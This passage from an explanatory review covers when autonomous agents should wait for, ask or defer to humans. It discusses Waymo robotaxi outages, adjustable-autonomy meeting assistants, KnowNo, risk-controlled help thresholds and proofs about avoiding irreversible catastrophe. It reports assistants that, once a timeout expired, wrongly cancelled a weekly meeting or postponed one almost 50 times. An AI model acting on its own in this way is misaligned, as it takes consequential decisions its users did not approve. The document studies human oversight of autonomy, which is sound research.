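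These fixes are for power cuts, but other events can also affect a whole fleet. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports Koopman's argument that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Even a car that has stopped safely can't wait indefinitely. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours.

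*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there on 18 November 2026, after robotaxis that could not get through flooded streets caused traffic jams. Five days later, Waymo announced another pause before the next storms arrived, according to *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026). Stopping in advance spares the cars from having to find a safe place during a flood, but it works only for hazards that someone can forecast.

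### When the person may not answer

It is a poor plan to wait indefinitely for an answer that may never come. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software assistants that managed meetings for the researchers' own group. An early version learned when to leave a decision to its user, but then waited with no time limit while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting when the time ran out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

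Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a sequence of steps. For example, H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide, and then the agent does. A step written D gains time by changing the arrangements, such as postponing the meeting. They score a decision by its expected quality minus the harm from the delay, and average this over the times when the person might answer.

Their model implies a simple rule for how long to wait. Let h be the chance that the person answers in the next minute, and let Q_H and Q_A be the expected quality of the person's decision and the agent's. Waiting another minute is worthwhile if its cost is less than

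h(Q_H − Q_A).

If h is 10% and the person's decision would be worth $50 more, the agent should wait while delay costs less than $5 a minute. A minute's delay costs much more once everyone is in the room for a meeting than it does beforehand. Postponing the meeting brings that cost back down, but the postponement has its own cost.

For a robotaxi in a long queue for help, h is close to zero, so it should stop waiting sooner if its own decision is safe enough. If crossing without confirmation would be dangerous, it needs something like a D step, such as pulling out of the traffic lane.

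The final version of the assistants planned such sequences by estimating the downsides and how likely people were to reply. Users could also forbid particular actions. Scerri and colleagues report that this version made consistently sensible choices over several months and thousands of decisions, though the users were their own research group.

### Deciding when to ask

KnowNo, a 2023 method, makes a robot ask for help when more than one action remains plausible. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that KnowNo scores the candidate actions and uses past tasks to set a cut-off. The cut-off might be low enough, for example, that the right action passes in 90% of tasks. Suppose the cut-off is 0.2, and a robot told to fetch "the mug" scores the red mug 0.55, the blue one 0.35 and a glass 0.10. Both mugs pass, so the robot asks. The 90% figure depends on new decisions resembling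 the past ones, which is less plausible when each action affects the next situation.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, set the threshold using complete tasks instead. They trained a network to predict how far a robot policy's next actions will be from an expert's. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the expert chooses the actions. They then run N test tasks at each of K candidate thresholds and count the failures, F. A threshold passes if

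Pr[Binomial(N, ε) ≤ F] ≤ δ/K,

where ε is the highest acceptable failure rate and δ is the permitted chance of approving any threshold that exceeds it. Of those that pass, they choose the one with the fewest requests for help. With ε = 10%, δ = 5%, ten candidates and 100 test tasks, a threshold passes only if the robot fails at most two tasks. The robot therefore has to do much better in the tests than the guarantee promises.

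Across three policies and four sets of simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over a similar system that could not ask for help. It met the target in most settings. Some improvement was to be expected because an expert did part of the work, so *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends reporting how often the robot needs intervention as well as how often it succeeds. The guarantee, like KnowNo's, can fail when conditions change.

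Uncertainty alone doesn't show whether asking for help will be useful. Jiang and colleagues trained a tunnel-exploring robot to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much after a person stepped in. This amounts to estimating both s and p in the cost formula. Their baseline asked for help whenever the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In simulation and in a study with a real robot, the learned policy explored more efficiently and made fewer unnecessary requests. It supported novices better without making experts do worse. However, the training data counted help as useful if the robot explored more ground afterwards, which it might sometimes have done without help.

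Learning when to ask is harder if the agent has never worked with its helper. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025), Danesh, Trinh and colleagues tested 23 methods in 19 simulated environments. An agent that had mastered its training tasks alone was given unfamiliar ones, and at every step it had to decide whether it or an expert should act. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a policy trained directly on the new tasks with the expert present.

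Danesh and colleagues found a useful way to choose between policies before deployment. They trained a weaker agent on a few of the training tasks and used the original agent as the expert. This simulates deployment without needing the real expert or the new tasks, but it requires a rough idea of how badly the original agent will do on those tasks.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An agent can't learn to avoid an irreversible mistake by trial and error, so it has to ask before acting. But Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking its mentor at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one.

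They also showed that an agent can do better if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn. This result, like the first, assumes that advice carries over between similar situations. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's choice in that state. The assumption is that

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖,

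where L is now a constant that limits how quickly the risk can change. Following advice from a state at distance d therefore adds at most Ld to the chance of catastrophe.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses this in an algorithm for deciding when to ask a mentor for help. The agent picks an action, then searches the unfamiliar states where it has already asked for help and finds the nearest one in which the mentor chose that action. If that state is more than ε away, the agent asks again. Otherwise it acts alone, though it also asks at random now and then to keep learning. If it departs from the mentor's choice R times while acting alone, the total added risk is at most LεR.

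A smaller ε makes each mistake less dangerous but requires more questions. The number needed to cover all possible states grows as 1/εⁿ, where n is the number of features that describe a state.

Over T steps, the best balance makes both the added risk and the share of steps with a question shrink roughly as

T^(−1/(2n+2)),

leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor in the risk. Both therefore approach zero, and the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's even though nobody ever resets it. But the approach can be extremely slow. With one feature, by this formula, the share of steps with a question falls to 1% at 100 million steps. With ten features, that takes 10⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with existing data could reduce the number of questions considerably.

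The paper also acknowledges that its algorithm is not ready for practical use. The agent has to observe the full state, know which class the mentor's policy belongs to, and measure the distance between states perfectly. The paper compares this last requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. The proof also assumes that the mentor answers every question before the agent has to act, which may not happen when a fleet of agents meets the same unfamiliar situation at once.
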